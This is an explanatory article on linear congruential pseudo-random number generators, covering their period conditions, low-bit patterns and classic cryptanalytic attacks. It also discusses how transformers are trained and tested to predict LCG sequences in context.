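# How transformers learn to predict linear congruential pseudo-random number sequences

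## Linear congruential generators and the patterns in their digits

A linear congruential generator (LCG) is an arithmetic rule for producing a sequence of numbers that look random. To get the next number, it multiplies the latest one by a constant, adds a second constant, divides by a third and keeps the remainder. Such sequences are called pseudo-random because anyone who knows the constants and the starting number can reproduce every term.

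In *The Art of Computer Programming*, Knuth lists uses for random numbers: simulating particle collisions or airport arrivals, sampling, testing programs, running randomized algorithms, and playing games. Early computer users tried printed tables and noise-driven machines. The tables took up memory, and the machines produced different numbers on every run, so users couldn't repeat a calculation exactly to check a program. In about 1946, John von Neumann suggested using the computer's own arithmetic instead. His method, which squares a number and keeps the middle digits, tended to fall into short repeating cycles. D. H. Lehmer introduced the linear congruential scheme in 1949, and by 1980, when an earlier version of Knuth's chapter appeared, the most popular generators were special cases of it.

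Many linear congruential generators (LCGs) are still in use. The standard C and Unix generators rand and drand48 are LCGs, according to the review *Random Number Generators for Parallel Computers* (1996). According to Android Developers' *Random*, Java's Random class updates a 48-bit number with a linear congruential formula. The generator repeats after 2^48 steps. PCG64, a generator in the Python numerical library NumPy, scrambles the output of a 128-bit LCG, according to NumPy's *Upgrading PCG64 with PCG64DXSM*.

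Researchers also use LCG sequences to study neural networks. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on LCG sequences and found that they could predict new ones. These sequences are useful because the output looks random, but the experimenter knows the exact rule and can compare it with what they find inside the trained network. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, call such generators a controlled benchmark for this reason. However, an LCG needs about 88 bits of state, meaning a modulus near 2^88, to pass BigCrush, a stringent set of statistical tests, and the largest modulus that Tao, Doshi and colleagues tried was 2^32. LCGs of that size have well-known weaknesses, and the most important one is already visible in a sequence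 of sixteen numbers.

### The rule and a small example

Write x(t) for the number at step t. The rule is

x(t+1) = (a·x(t) + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m, so that every number lies between 0 and m − 1. The constant m is the *modulus*, a the *multiplier* and c the *increment*. The starting number x(0) is the *seed*. These four choices fix the whole sequence.

With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and seed 0, the next number is 5·0 + 3 = 3. Then 5·3 + 3 = 18, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 16. The next two numbers are 5·2 + 3 = 13 and 4, the remainder of 5·13 + 3 = 68. The table continues the sequence to the end of its cycle and adds each number's binary form and its remainders after division by 8, 4 and 2.

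| t | x(t) | binary | mod 8 | mod 4 | mod 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0011 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0010 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 1101 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0111 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 0110 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 11 | 1011 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1010 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 | 0101 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
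| 12 | 12 | 1100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 15 | 1111 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 14 | 14 | 1110 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | 9 | 1001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The next step gives 5·9 + 3 = 48, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 16, so the sequence starts again. Every LCG eventually loops like this, because each number depends only on the one before it and there are only m possible numbers. The length of the loop, called the *period*, is at most m. A sequence that reaches this maximum, as the example does, is a *full-period sequence* and visits each of the m numbers exactly once before it repeats.

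### When an LCG reaches full period

Most choices of a and c fall short. One of Knuth's examples has m = 10 and a = c = x(0) = 7, and runs 7, 6, 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 0, with a period of only 4. The Hull-Dobell theorem gives the exact conditions. An LCG has period m if and only if

1. c and m have no common factor greater than 1;
2. a − 1 is a multiple of every prime that divides m;
3. a − 1 is a multiple of 4 if m is a multiple of 4.

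The theorem is named after Hull and Dobell, whose paper *Random number generators* appeared in 1962. In *The Art of Computer Programming*, Knuth credits them with proving that the conditions suffice for any modulus, and Martin Greenberger with the earlier proof for powers of two. The example meets all three conditions because 3 shares no factor greater than 1 with 16, and a − 1 = 4 is a multiple of both 2 and 4.

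Each condition is necessary. If some prime p divides both m and c, a sequence that passes through 0 contains only multiples of p from then on, so it never reaches 1. If a − 1 is not a multiple of some prime p dividing m, exactly one remainder mod p maps to itself under the rule. A sequence that lands on that remainder never leaves it, so no sequence cycles through every remainder. This happens in Knuth's example with p = 5, where the rule sends 3 to 7·3 + 7 = 28, which is 3 mod 5, while the sequence itself cycles through the remainders 2, 1, 4 and 0. For the last condition, suppose that 4 divides m. The second condition already makes a odd, so if a − 1 is not a multiple of 4, a leaves remainder 3 after division by 4. Two steps of the rule then return every number to its original remainder mod 4, so a sequence reaches only two of the four remainders.

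Proving that the conditions are sufficient takes more work, but the small example shows the main idea. Starting from 0, the number after n steps is c·(a^n − 1)/(a − 1), reduced mod m. The loop closes when this expression, before reduction, is a multiple of 16. Since c is odd, the fraction itself must then contain at least four factors of two. For a = 5 and n = 1, 2, 4, 8, the fraction equals 1, 6, 156 and 97,656, which contain zero, one, two and three factors of two. Each doubling of n adds exactly one, so the loop first closes at n = 16. Knuth's proof shows that the same pattern holds for every prime p, with each multiplication of n by p adding exactly one factor of p.

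The conditions are easy to satisfy when m is a power of two. For m = 16, they allow a = 1, 5, 9 or 13 and any odd c, which makes 32 pairs. For m = 2^16, Tao and Barkeshli count 16,384 valid multipliers and 32,768 valid increments, which makes more than 500 million pairs. Practical generators also meet the conditions. For example, the increment in PCG64 is always odd, according to NumPy.

The theorem matters here because Tao and colleagues tested their networks only on full-period sequences, whose digits follow an especially regular pattern. A full-period sequence need not be random. For example, the rule with a = c = 1 meets every condition of the theorem, and it just counts upward.

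### Why the low digits repeat early

In the last column of the table, the remainders mod 2 repeat the cycle 0, 1. The remainders mod 4 repeat 0, 3, 2, 1, and those mod 8 repeat 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1. So the remainders repeat every 2, 4 and 8 steps, although the full numbers repeat only every 16.

These remainders are the low-order binary digits. A number's remainder mod 2 is its last bit, its remainder mod 4 is its last two bits, and so on. Someone who has seen only the first eight numbers of the example can therefore tell that the ninth ends in 000, like the first, so it must be 0 or 8.

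The reason is short. Without the word "mod", the rule reads

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + c − q·m

for some whole number q, the number of times that m goes into a·x(t) + c. Now let m be a power of two and keep only the remainders after division by a smaller power, 2^k. Because 2^k divides m, the term q·m leaves no remainder and drops out. With z(t) for x(t) mod 2^k, what is left is

z(t+1) = (a·z(t) + c) mod 2^k.

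The lowest k bits follow an LCG with the same multiplier and increment but the smaller modulus 2^k. They do not depend on the higher bits because carries only move left, as in long multiplication. The smaller generator also satisfies the Hull-Dobell conditions, since c is still odd and a − 1 is still a multiple of 4, so its period is exactly 2^k.

The k-th lowest bit, counting from one, also has period exactly 2^k on its own. The lowest k bits together have period 2^k, and the lowest k − 1 bits have period 2^(k−1). If the k-th bit also repeated after 2^(k−1) steps, all k bits together would repeat then too, contradicting their period of 2^k. The second half of the k-th bit's period is the first half with zeros and ones exchanged. In the table, the second lowest bit runs 0, 1, 1, 0 and the third lowest runs 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.

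(The main text of Tao and colleagues numbers the bits from zero but still gives bit w a period of 2^w, which would make the lowest bit constant. Their appendix counts from one, and with that count the periods come out right.)

Programmers have long known about this weakness. Knuth warned in *The Art of Computer Programming* that when the modulus is a power of two, the right-hand digits are "much less random than the left-hand digits". Even if an LCG misses full period, its lowest bit either stays constant or strictly alternates, and its lowest four bits repeat after at most 16 steps. Knuth still considered such a modulus satisfactory for most purposes, because most applications hardly depend on the low-order bits. A predictor, however, can start with these repeating bits. For m = 2048 (2^11), the modulus that Tao and colleagues study most closely, the eleven bits have periods 2, 4, 8 and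 so on up to 2048. After 64 numbers, the lowest six bits have all completed a cycle, while the highest bit has gone through about three per cent of its own.

### Jumping several steps at once

The rule connects neighbours, but it also implies a rule for numbers that lie further apart. Applying it twice gives

x(t+2) = a·(a·x(t) + c) + c = a²·x(t) + (a + 1)·c, reduced mod m.

Applying it r times gives the *r-step iteration*:

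x(t+r) = a^r·x(t) + (1 + a + a² + … + a^(r−1))·c, reduced mod m.

Taking every r-th number of an LCG sequence defined by x_{n+1} = (a x_n + c) mod m gives another LCG sequence with the same modulus, multiplier a^r, and increment c(1 + a + … + a^{r−1}).

With r = 4 in the example, the new multiplier is 5^4 = 625, which is 39·16 + 1 and so leaves remainder 1. The new increment is (1 + 5 + 25 + 125)·3 = 468, which leaves remainder 4. The complicated-looking sequence therefore obeys

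x(t+4) = (x(t) + 4) mod 16.

Taking every fourth row of the table confirms this. Starting from the first row gives 0, 4, 8, 12; from the second, 3, 7, 11, 15; from the third, 2, 6, 10, 14; and from the fourth, 13, 1, 5, 9. Each value is the previous one plus 4, modulo 16, with no multiplication.

Part of this pattern comes from the small modulus, and part of it is general. A jump of r = 2^k steps covers a whole number of cycles of each of the lowest k bits, so those bits are unchanged and can be copied. The higher bits also become easier to predict because their periods shorten. According to the general formula from Tao and colleagues, keeping only every r-th term reduces the period of the w-th lowest bit from 2^w to 2^w / gcd(r, 2^w). For r = 4, the period of the third-lowest bit falls from 8 to 2, and that of the fourth falls from 16 to 4.

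The new multiplier, a^r, also matches 1 in more of its low bits each time the jump r doubles. In the example, a − 1 = 4 contains two factors of two, a² − 1 = 24 contains three and a^4 − 1 = 624 contains four. In any full-period sequence whose modulus is a power of two, a^r − 1 for r = 2^k contains at least k + 2 factors of two. On the lowest k + 2 bits, a jump of 2^k steps therefore only adds a fixed number. The lowest k of those bits stay the same, the next one always flips, and the one after that depends on a and c in a simple way. A jump of 4 covers all four bits when the modulus is 16, but only the lowest four of eleven when the modulus is 2048, where multiplication still affects the other seven. Longer jumps cover more bits, but they need a number from further back, so they can be used only once enough of the sequence has appeared.

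### Moduli with more than one prime factor

The same argument about remainders works for any divisor d of m, so the remainders x(t) mod d follow an LCG with modulus d. The choice of m determines which divisors exist, and therefore which digits show the pattern.

When m = 7776 = 2^5·3^5 = 32·243, ordinary binary digits are a poor fit, because 64 does not divide 7776 and the sixth binary digit follows no small rule of its own. A better description of a number x uses two remainders, x mod 32 and x mod 243. Since 32 and 243 have no common factor, each pair of remainders belongs to exactly one number below 7776. The first remainder is written with five binary digits and the second with five base-3 digits. For instance, 5000 has remainders 8 and 140, which become 01000 in binary and 12012 in base 3. This is the *residue number system (RNS) representation*, which consists of a number's remainders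 modulo the prime-power factors of m, each written in digits of its own prime base. When m is a power of two, there is only one such factor, so the RNS representation is the ordinary binary form.

By the same proof as before, the k-th lowest base-3 digit in a full-period sequence has period 3^k, and the k-th lowest binary digit has period 2^k. For example, a = 13 and c = 5 meet the full-period conditions because a − 1 = 12 is a multiple of 2, 3 and 4. With seed 0, the sequence begins 0, 5, 70, 915, 4124, 6961, 4962. Its remainders mod 2 alternate, and its remainders mod 3 run 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0.

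In general, a jump simplifies the sequence to the extent that it shares prime factors with the modulus. A jump of 8 steps brings back the lowest three binary digits but does not simplify the base-3 digits, because their periods share no factor with 8. A jump of 9 brings back the lowest two base-3 digits but does not simplify the binary ones. A jump of 6 preserves the lowest digit in both bases. For example, 0 and 4962, which are six steps apart in the sequence above, both leave remainder 0 when divided by 2 and by 3.

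The choice of modulus can also remove particular patterns. Knuth gives the example of m = 2^35 − 1, the product of the primes 31, 71, 127 and 122,921. The remainders modulo those four primes are not very random, but the lowest bit is satisfactory because 2 does not divide m. A prime modulus has no smaller divisors except 1, so it produces no digit patterns of this kind. However, if m is prime or a product of distinct primes, the second Hull-Dobell condition allows a full period only when a = 1, and the generator then just adds c at every step. Every full-period LCG with a ≠ 1 therefore has a modulus with a repeated prime factor, and so has digits that repeat early. Any test that uses only full-period sequences from such generators is limited to sequences with this weakness.

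### What a transformer does with a sequence

A transformer takes as input a series of *tokens* drawn from a fixed list. In their experiments with smaller moduli, Tao and colleagues gave every possible number its own token, so a network for m = 2048 has 2048 tokens. Each token is only a label, so the token for 13 doesn't indicate that the number is odd, larger than 12, or 1101 in binary.

The network first replaces each token with its *embedding*, a list of adjustable numbers (768 in many of these experiments), and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the sequence. Training sets the values in both lists, and if a property such as oddness helps prediction, the arrangement of the embeddings can come to reflect it.

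The rest of the network is a stack of *layers*, each with two parts. The first is one or more *attention heads*. At every position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, then combines their information in proportion to the weights. Information moves between positions only through attention, so a jump back of 64 steps, for example, would show up as a large weight on the position 64 places earlier. The second part is the *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It forms many weighted sums of its inputs, passes them through a simple non-linear function (in the networks that Tao and colleagues analyzed, one that sets negative values to zero), and combines the results into new sums. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its list a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts all the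 network's weights to raise the probability of the number that followed.

The numbers that the network has received so far are its *context*. A network trained on a single LCG sequence could just memorize it, so the experiments train on many sequences with different multipliers, increments and seeds, then test on multipliers and increments that were not in the training data. The weights stay fixed during testing, so the network must get any information it needs about the new a and c from the context. Predicting the sequence correctly under these conditions is called *in-context prediction*. A person who knew about digit periods would face a similar task if given the first half of the table above without the values of a and c.

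## Ways to predict the next number, and how each would show in the results

Someone who sees the start of an LCG sequence, but not a or c, can predict the rest in at least four ways: waiting for the sequence to repeat, copying the low digits that have already repeated, combining earlier numbers in fixed proportions, or solving for the constants. A trained network could in principle do any of these. They need very different amounts of context, so a plot of accuracy against position narrows down what a network might be doing before anyone looks inside it.

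Position T means predicting x(T) from the T numbers x(0) to x(T−1), and accuracy is the share of test sequences for which the prediction is exactly right. The sequences have full period unless stated otherwise. The expected accuracies and difference rules are calculated here from the full-period conditions and are not findings about any network.

### Copying a whole cycle

The simplest method is to wait until the sequence starts repeating and then copy it. A full-period sequence first repeats a number at x(m) = x(0), so there is nothing to copy before then. For m = 2048, accuracy would stay near chance, about 1 in 2048, for more than two thousand positions and then jump to 100%. In one experiment with this modulus, Tao and colleagues gave the network a context of 256 numbers, which is too short for the jump to occur.

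Cycle copying does much better on sequences that fall short of full period. If m = 2048 and a is even, a^11 is a multiple of 2^11, so the 11-step iteration multiplies the old number by zero modulo 2048 and the sequence is constant from x(11) onwards. Half of all multipliers are even, so if multipliers were drawn at random, a predictor that repeated the latest number would score at least 50% at later positions. This is a good reason to test on full-period sequences, where the shortcut fails.

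### Copying the low digits

When m = 2^n, the lowest k bits repeat every 2^k steps. From position 2^k on, a predictor can copy those bits from x(T−2^k) and guess the other n − k, which gives an accuracy of 2^(k−n). With m = 2048 and T = 128, it copies seven bits and guesses four, so it is right 1 time in 16. Accuracy stays at 1/16 until position 256, then doubles to 1/8. The accuracy curve is a staircase that doubles at every power of two, reaching 1/2 at position 1024 and 100% only at position 2048.

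The predictor has to guess the remaining bits because copying the whole earlier number would always fail, since the next bit up always flips over a jump of 2^k steps. A predictor that also flips this bit doubles its accuracy, to 1/8 at position 128. It can get one more bit by using the previous number. On the lowest k + 2 bits, a jump of 2^k steps adds the same amount everywhere in the sequence, so the change from x(T−1−2^k) to x(T−1) is also the change from x(T−2^k) to x(T). This raises accuracy to 1/4 from position 129. These refinements raise the accuracy staircase without changing its doubling pattern.

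Per-bit accuracy is more informative than overall accuracy. With plain copying, the lowest k bits are always right and each higher bit is right half the time.

Digit copying is much stronger for a modulus with several prime factors, because the predictor can copy each remainder separately. For m = 7776 = 32·243, the remainders mod 32 and mod 243 have both completed a cycle by position 243, so accuracy reaches 100% there, long before the full sequence repeats. Copying is enough even earlier for two of the three moduli that Tao and colleagues held out of training in an unseen-modulus experiment, from position 25 for 1800 = 8·9·25 and from position 49 for 2352 = 16·3·49. For the third, 2048, copying alone needs the full 2048 numbers. A network with a context of a few hundred numbers could therefore get perfect scores on 1800 and 2352 without computing any digit it had not already seen.

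### Difference rules

The small example from the previous section, with m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, also obeys

x(t) = 2·x(t−2) − x(t−4), reduced mod 16.

The sequence starts 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8. The rule gives 2·2 − 0 = 4 for x(4), 2·13 − 3 = 23 ≡ 7 (mod 16) for x(5), and 2·6 − 4 = 8 for x(8), all of which match the sequence. The rule doesn't use a or c, and it works for all 32 pairs of a and c that give full period at this modulus.

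It works because the change over two steps is the same as the change over the two steps before, so the *second difference* at spacing 2 is zero mod 16. To see when this happens in general, let

u(t) = x(t+1) − x(t).

Subtracting the LCG rule at one step from the rule at the next removes c and leaves u(t+1) = a·u(t) mod m. The change over r steps is the sum of r such differences, so

x(t+r) − x(t) = (1 + a + … + a^(r−1))·u(t) mod m.

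Moving r places along the sequence multiplies this by a^r. Subtracting two of these changes that lie r places apart therefore multiplies by a^r − 1, and so does every further round of subtraction. The d-th difference at spacing r is

(1 + a + … + a^(r−1))·(a^r − 1)^(d−1)·u(t) mod m.

Now let m = 2^n and r = 2^k. As the previous section showed, the sum in the first bracket contains exactly k factors of two, and a^r − 1 contains at least k + 2. The product contains at least k + (d−1)(k+2) = d(k+2) − 2 of them. Whenever

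d(k+2) − 2 ≥ n,

the d-th difference at spacing 2^k is zero mod m, whatever the multiplier, increment and seed. In the example, n = 4, d = 2 and k = 1, and the left side is exactly 4.

For m = 2048, n is 11, and there is a choice between a few numbers far apart and more numbers close together:

| Order d | Spacing | Rule, reduced mod 2048 | Works from position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | x(t) = 2x(t−32) − x(t−64) | 64 |
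| 3 | 8 | x(t) = 3x(t−8) − 3x(t−16) + x(t−24) | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | x(t) = 4x(t−4) − 6x(t−8) + 4x(t−12) − x(t−16) | 16 |
| 7 | 1 | x(t) = 7x(t−1) − 21x(t−2) + 35x(t−3) − 35x(t−4) + 21x(t−5) − 7x(t−6) + x(t−7) | 7 |

So a predictor can be perfect from position 7 without ever working out a or c.

The same formula covers other moduli. With spacing 1, the first bracket is just 1 and the third difference is (a−1)²·u(t). Full period at m = 1800 requires a − 1 to be a multiple of 4, 3 and 5, hence of 60, and 60² = 3600 is twice 1800. At m = 2352 it must be a multiple of 84, and 84² = 7056 is three times 2352. In both cases (a−1)² is a multiple of m, so third differences vanish and

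x(t) = 3x(t−1) − 3x(t−2) + x(t−3), reduced mod m.

For instance, m = 1800, a = 61, c = 7 and seed 0 give 0, 7, 434, 1281. The rule predicts the last number as 3·434 − 3·7 + 0 = 1281. At m = 7776, where a − 1 need only be a multiple of 12, prediction requires sixth differences.

All of these rules require knowing m to take the remainder, and most of those with short spacings also depend on the full-period conditions. For example, m = 2048, a = 3, c = 1 and seed 0 don't meet these conditions, and the seventh-difference rule gives 1029 for x(7) instead of the correct 1093. The rule with spacing 32 holds for every odd multiplier. If a leaves remainder 3 after division by 4, a^32 − 1 contains at least seven factors of two and the sum in the first bracket at least six, for a total of at least thirteen, and only eleven are required.

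### Solving for the constants

A predictor can also recover the generator itself. If m is known, three numbers are enough. In a full-period sequence, u(t) equals (a−1)·x(t) + c mod m. Every prime factor of m divides a − 1 but not c, so none of them divides u(t). It is therefore possible to divide by u(t) mod m, and

a = u(1)/u(0) mod m, and c = x(1) − a·x(0) mod m.

Suppose that m = 2048 and the sequence starts 1, 36, 211. The differences are 35 and 175, so a = 5 and c = 36 − 5 = 31. This method would give chance accuracy for the first few positions and 100% from position 3.

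*Cryptanalysis of Pseudorandom Generators*, a chapter hosted by the University of Mainz, proves that three numbers are enough to predict any LCG with a known modulus. If the LCG does not have full period, however, they may not identify the multiplier a. In the chapter's example with m = 24, any of twelve multipliers, each with a suitable increment, produces the sequence 1, 13, 1, 13, …. The next number is obvious, even though nobody could tell from the output which multiplier produced it. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't prove that a predictor has found the multiplier.

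If m is unknown, the differences still give it away. Both u(t+2)·u(t) and u(t+1)² equal a²·u(t)² mod m, so

u(t+2)·u(t) − u(t+1)²

is a multiple of m. Here the differences have to stay ordinary whole numbers, negative ones included, because nobody can take remainders yet. Several such multiples usually have m as their greatest common divisor (gcd).

Tao and colleagues use the sequence with m = 2048, a = 5, c = 31 and seed 1 as an example in their study of unseen moduli. Its first six numbers are 1, 36, 211, 1086, 1365 and 712, with differences 35, 175, 875, 279 and −653. Three values follow:

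- 875·35 − 175² = 0
- 279·175 − 875² = −716,800
- (−653)·875 − 279² = −649,216

The first is zero because the rule produced 1, 36, 211 and 1086 without reaching 2048, so the modulus has not yet affected the sequence. The gcd of 716,800 and 649,216 is 2048, which gives m. Then a = 5 and c = 31 follow as before, and the next number is 1543, the remainder when 5·712 + 31 = 3591 is divided by 2048. The largest number seen so far, 1365, shows only that m is at least 1366.

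The gcd can be too large. Here the two values are 350 and 317 times the modulus, and 350 and 317 share no factor, so their gcd is the modulus itself. If such cofactors behaved like random whole numbers, two of them would share no factor about 61% of the time, and three about 83%. Exact algebra with an unknown modulus should therefore produce a steep rise in accuracy beginning roughly at position 5, rather than a single jump. An exception is the counting sequence with a = c = 1 and seed 0, where, as the Mainz chapter points out, m cannot be determined until the count returns to zero. A predictor that kept adding 1 would be wrong only at that point.

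### Comparing the curves

The table below gives the expected accuracies for m = 2048 and a = 5, with m known. The second-difference column is for a predictor that always uses the widest spacing that fits, keeps the bits the rule guarantees, and guesses the rest.

| Position | Whole cycle | Low digits | Second differences | Exact algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2048 | 1/512 | 1/128 | 1 |
| 16 | 1/2048 | 1/128 | 1/8 | 1 |
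| 32 | 1/2048 | 1/64 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 64 | 1/2048 | 1/32 | 1 | 1 |
| 128 | 1/2048 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |
| 1024 | 1/2048 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2048 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Digit copying and second differences would both make accuracy rise in steps at powers of two, so the steps Tao and colleagues observed alone don't show which method a network uses. The size of each step is more informative. Copying adds one correct bit at each power of two, so accuracy doubles. A second difference at spacing 2^k guarantees the lowest 2k + 2 bits from position 2^(k+1) on, so each power of two adds two bits and accuracy quadruples. Copying the predictable bits and guessing the rest at random is right at most 1 time in 16 up to position 255 and 1 time in 8 at position 256. High accuracy near the end of a 256-number context would therefore rule out that method, but it would not show which of the stronger methods the network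 had learned.

Splitting the results by multiplier also helps distinguish the second-difference rule from plain digit copying. The second-difference rule guarantees more bits when a − 1 has more factors of two. At position 16, it guarantees only eight bits for a = 5, but all eleven for a = 65, since 64 has six factors of two. A predictor that relied on the rule would therefore be right 1 time in 8 for a = 5 and every time for a = 65. Plain digit copying gives the same curve for both multipliers.

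High-order difference rules are harder to tell from exact algebra. At m = 2048, the difference rule reaches 100% accuracy at position 7 and exact algebra at position 3. At m = 1800 and m = 2352, with the modulus known, both reach 100% at position 3, so no accuracy curve on full-period sequences could separate them. Sequences that break the full-period conditions could, because exact algebra still works on them while the third-difference rule generally fails. Tao and colleagues report test scores only for full-period sequences, so their results don't include this comparison.

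A network might combine these methods, for example by copying the low bits and getting the higher ones from a difference rule, or it might carry out the algebra unreliably. An accuracy curve is most useful for ruling methods out. A slow climb is unlikely if the network is doing reliable exact algebra, and early success is unlikely if it is copying.

### Inferring a generator from its output

Cryptographers worked on the same prediction problem decades earlier, because a cipher that adds predictable numbers to a message is easy to break. Reeds (1977), in *"Cracking" a Random Number Generator*, explained that a generator can pass the usual statistical tests and still be useless for secrecy if four of its numbers are enough to predict the fifth.

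Reeds's example was a cipher based on an LCG with m = 8397, a = 4381 and c = 7364. A codebreaker who guesses that the message contains the word "Pakistan" recovers four consecutive outputs: 1865, 7648, 825 and 2582. Eliminating c and then a leaves 36,392,598 as a multiple of m, the same quantity as in the gcd method apart from its sign. Reeds had only one such value, so he factored it into 2·3³·11·197·311 and looked for a divisor that could be the modulus. It had to be greater than 7648, the largest output, and could not exceed 10,000 because of the cipher's four-digit format. The only divisor in that range is 27·311 = 8397. With the generator recovered, the codebreaker can decrypt the next words, "and Israel".

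Factoring becomes the difficult step when the numbers are larger. In *Inferring a Sequence Generated by a Linear Congruence* (1983), Joan Plumstead, who later published as Joan Boyar, presented her method for avoiding it. The Mainz chapter works through a version of this method with Reeds's generator, starting from 2134, 2160, 6905, 3778 and 8295. It combines the differences between these numbers into a stand-in multiplier, 416,881,843, which gives correct differences mod m although m is still unknown. It then multiplies the first difference by this number, without taking a remainder, to predict the second. The prediction is too large by 10,838,923,173, which must be a multiple of m and serves as a provisional modulus. The next prediction, reduced by that modulus, is also wrong. The gcd of its error and the provisional modulus is 8397, which is m, and the true a and c follow from it.

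Plumstead's algorithm receives the correct number after each wrong prediction and uses it to revise later predictions, so the number of errors is a natural measure of its success. *Inferring Sequences Produced by a Linear Congruential Generator Missing Low-Order Bits* (Boyar, 1989) gives the maximum as 2 + log₂ m, not counting the first three numbers. For m = 2048, that is 13 errors, however long the sequence. A transformer tested on next-number prediction also receives the correct number after each prediction, right or wrong, because that number is added to its context.

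In *How to Predict Congruential Generators*, Krawczyk (1990) predicts the next number without searching for the generator's coefficients. His predictor writes the latest input to the generator as a combination of earlier inputs, then applies the same combination to the outputs that followed them. In the Mainz chapter's example, which uses Reeds's generator with m known, 4016 times the second number plus 4382 times the third gives the fourth, 3778, after reduction mod 8397. Copying a cycle and taking differences also combine earlier numbers, but in proportions fixed in advance. Krawczyk computes the proportions from the sequence itself, so his method also works where a fixed difference rule fails.

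One defence against prediction is to output only the high-order bits of each number, which hides the bits that repeat soonest. If a generator with m = 2048 outputs only its top five bits, the lowest visible bit has period 128, so copying earlier bits doesn't help before position 128. Hiding the low-order bits also hinders the algebraic method, which needs exact differences between numbers.

Several authors nevertheless broke such truncated LCGs, under different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In *Deciphering a linear congruential encryption*, Knuth (1985) showed how to deduce the multiplier, increment and seed of an LCG on a binary computer from the leading bits of its outputs. Boyar notes that Knuth assumed the modulus was a known power of two. Frieze, Kannan and Lagarias had a much faster method in 1984 that worked even with half of the bits missing, but the attacker had to know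 both the multiplier a and the modulus m. With Håstad and Shamir, they generalized it in *Reconstructing truncated integer variables satisfying linear congruences* (1988). One of that paper's two algorithms recovers the hidden numbers from either their high or their low bits, and the other works from any block of consecutive bits. By Boyar's account, these methods fail for a small set of exceptional multipliers.

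Stern's attack in *Secret Linear Congruential Generators Are Not Cryptographically Secure* (1987) needed only the modulus. He also gave an attack for an unknown modulus, but Boyar points out that it rests on two unproven assumptions. Boyar's own algorithm doesn't need a, c or m and works for every multiplier and modulus, but it tolerates very few missing bits, and that number grows only like log log m. It guesses the missing bits and backtracks when the guesses lead to a contradiction. It has to get the missing bits right at only four places at once, with at most one further choice between two candidates later. With t missing bits, it therefore needs at most 2·(2^t)^4 sets of guesses, which is 32 for one missing bit and 8192 for three.

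In *On Stern's attack against secret truncated linear congruential generators*, Contini and Shparlinski later simplified Stern's attack and reduced the data it needs. They also found limits to where it applies, and concluded that a truncated LCG with secret constants may not be insecure if its designer chooses the parameters properly. Their analysis, like Stern's, is heuristic.

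## Preparing the sequences, training the network and testing it

Cryptographers designed these attacks by hand, knowing that a linear rule had produced the numbers. A transformer starts with random weights and learns only from examples, so what it learns depends on the sequences in its training set. How to interpret its score depends on which sequences the experimenter held out of training.

Tao and colleagues set up two tasks. In the *fixed-modulus task*, all training and test sequences share one modulus, but the test multipliers and increments are new. In the *unseen-modulus task*, the network trains on many moduli, and the test moduli are new as well.

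### Data for a fixed modulus

Tao and colleagues built the test set first. For a given modulus, they listed the multipliers and increments that satisfy the Hull-Dobell conditions and randomly set aside 64 of each. Pairing each reserved multiplier with each reserved increment gave 64² = 4096 test generators, and they ran each from several random seeds.

For training, they drew 100,000 sequences with other multipliers and increments, each from a random seed. With a context of 256, a sequence contains 257 numbers. The network receives the first 256 and predicts the next number at each position. The training constants did not have to satisfy the Hull-Dobell conditions, so the training periods vary widely. At m = 2048, 448 of the 1983 remaining multipliers and 960 of the 1984 remaining increments allow full period. If the training constants were sampled uniformly from those remaining, about 11%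 of the training sequences had full period, compared with all of the test sequences.

Holding out multipliers (a) and increments (c) stops the network from scoring well by recalling sequences. Holding out only seeds would not prevent this, because a full-period generator with fixed a and c has a single cycle, and a new seed just starts it at a different point. Testing only on full-period sequences removes the other shortcut, copying whole numbers from earlier in the context.

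It also matters whether the experimenter holds out individual multipliers and increments or only pairs of them. For unseen moduli, Tao and colleagues mention 64² held-out pairs in their main text and 64 held-out values in their appendix. They also write that they chose training multipliers and increments "excluding the ones reserved for testing", which fits the stricter reading, that they held out values. If they had removed only the 4096 test pairs at m = 2048, out of about 4.2 million, each test multiplier would still have appeared in roughly 49 training sequences, with other increments. A network could then learn to recognize familiar multipliers, because each difference between neighbouring numbers is a times the previous difference, whatever the increment. Removing the values themselves takes out about 258,000 pairs and prevents this, so holding out values is the better choice for anyone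 repeating the experiment.

### Data for unseen moduli

The second task adds a step at the beginning:

1. Choose the test moduli and keep them out of training.
2. For each test modulus, choose 64 multipliers and 64 increments that give full period, and reserve them for testing.
3. Sample training moduli between the context length and 1.2 times the largest test modulus.
4. For each training modulus, choose some multipliers and increments that are not reserved, and generate one sequence per combination from a random seed.

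For the moduli in these experiments, 400,000 training sequences were enough. Tao and colleagues recommend that the number of training moduli be at least a quarter of the test modulus, with equal numbers of multipliers and increments for each. For a test modulus of 2048, this gives 512 training moduli out of 2201 candidates between 256 and 2457. Each gets about 28 multipliers and 28 increments, since 512·28·28 is just over 400,000.

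They do not explain the limits of the range, but both make sense. The lower limit excludes moduli smaller than the context length, which can produce only sequences that repeat within the context. The upper limit ensures that training can cover all the numbers in the test. Each number has its own token, and a network trained only on moduli below 1500 would have had no training on the token for 1800. The upper limit also means that the task does not test whether a network can handle a modulus larger than any in its training set.

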